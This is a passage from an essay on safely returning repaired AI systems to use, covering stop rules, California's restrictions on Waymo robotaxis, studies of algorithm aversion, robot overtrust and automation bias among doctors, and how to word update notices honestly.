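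The rule should also specify who can stop the system without asking permission, what happens to the work it was doing, and what evidence would allow it to resume. Radiologists would have to take back the portable scans the same day, so the hospital needs enough radiologists on call. Missing data should also count as a reason to stop, because if nobody has reread the sample for two months, the hospital can't know whether its rule would have triggered.

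Outsiders can also have the power to stop a system. California's new rules let emergency officials order a company's driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This clearly puts the burden of proof on Waymo, but the published statement gives no number of closures that the cars must handle correctly. A numerical criterion would help Waymo plan its tests and help others judge the DMV's decision.

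### How people respond to a repaired system

The hospital also has to monitor how much its doctors trust the model, because the repair brings little benefit if they distrust a good model, and their checks provide little protection if they trust a bad one.

People can lose confidence in a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. The newspaper employee whose Waymo got stuck in Atlanta sensibly limited her doubt to bad weather, saying she wasn't sure she would take one again in those conditions.

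In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation after it had made a mistake. Apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons to trust the robot could all restore trust if the robot gave them when it next asked for trust, but not if it gave them immediately after the mistake. The building was virtual, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. The experiment also shows a danger, because people could regain trust in the robot without any evidence that it had improved.

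In a real building, the same group found that people trusted a robot too much rather than too little. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room, and the researchers then set off a smoke alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Seeing a failure therefore doesn't reliably make people careful, particularly under pressure.

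Medical studies have found similar over-reliance among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and a language model's advice. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73% among doctors who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases and 85% among those who received no deliberately wrong advice. The doctors had already been trained to use AI, so training alone is unlikely to solve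 the problem. Both studies used more wrong advice than a good model would give, which makes the effect easier to measure, but we can infer little from them about how much harm it does in ordinary use.

The hospital cannot easily measure over-reliance from its own records. With 140 portable scans a month and an error rate of 0.7%, the model makes about one mistake a month, so it would take years to find out how often doctors catch its mistakes. The hospital could instead have doctors practise on a mix of old scans that the model read correctly and incorrectly, and count how many wrong readings they accept. It should also count how many correct readings they reject, because a doctor who rejected every reading would catch every mistake.

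A repair can make experienced users worse at spotting mistakes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports that a more accurate model can lower the combined performance of person and model if it starts to fail where the old one was reliable. If the hospital's repaired model made new mistakes on ordinary scans, doctors who had learned to trust the old model on those scans and doubt it on portable ones could miss them.

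Telling doctors only that the developer has fixed the model would therefore be misleading. The notice should state that the new model misread 3 of 456 portable scans in testing and makes some new mistakes on ordinary scans, and that radiologists still read the hardest portable scans. It should also explain how to report a suspected mistake, but it can be short. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The hospital could show the notice beside each reading for the first few weeks, while doctors are deciding whether to trust the model.

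### Testing on the public

A staged return exposes people to a system whose safety is still partly in doubt. Waymo's passengers choose to ride and can decline a freeway trip, but workers in a closed lane have no such choice and gain nothing from the test.

The usual reply is that tests can't remove all doubt, so any return to use is partly an experiment, and a staged return puts fewer people at risk than a sudden one. Keeping the system out of use can also do harm. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix to be 76% lower than that of human drivers, although the institute's researchers acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult. If the true difference is anywhere near that large, replacing Waymo trips with human-driven ones would lead to more crashes.

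But that figure is an average over all driving, and a road worker's risk depends on what the cars do at closed lanes. The reply is convincing only if the operator has already done the tests that put nobody at risk, the system is at least as safe as the alternative for the people most exposed to it, and someone is counting the failures and is ready to stop. During the California ban, Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Such tests still expose road workers to some risk, but a specialist can take over before a car enters a closed lane, and each closure the car meets adds to the evidence Waymo needs.
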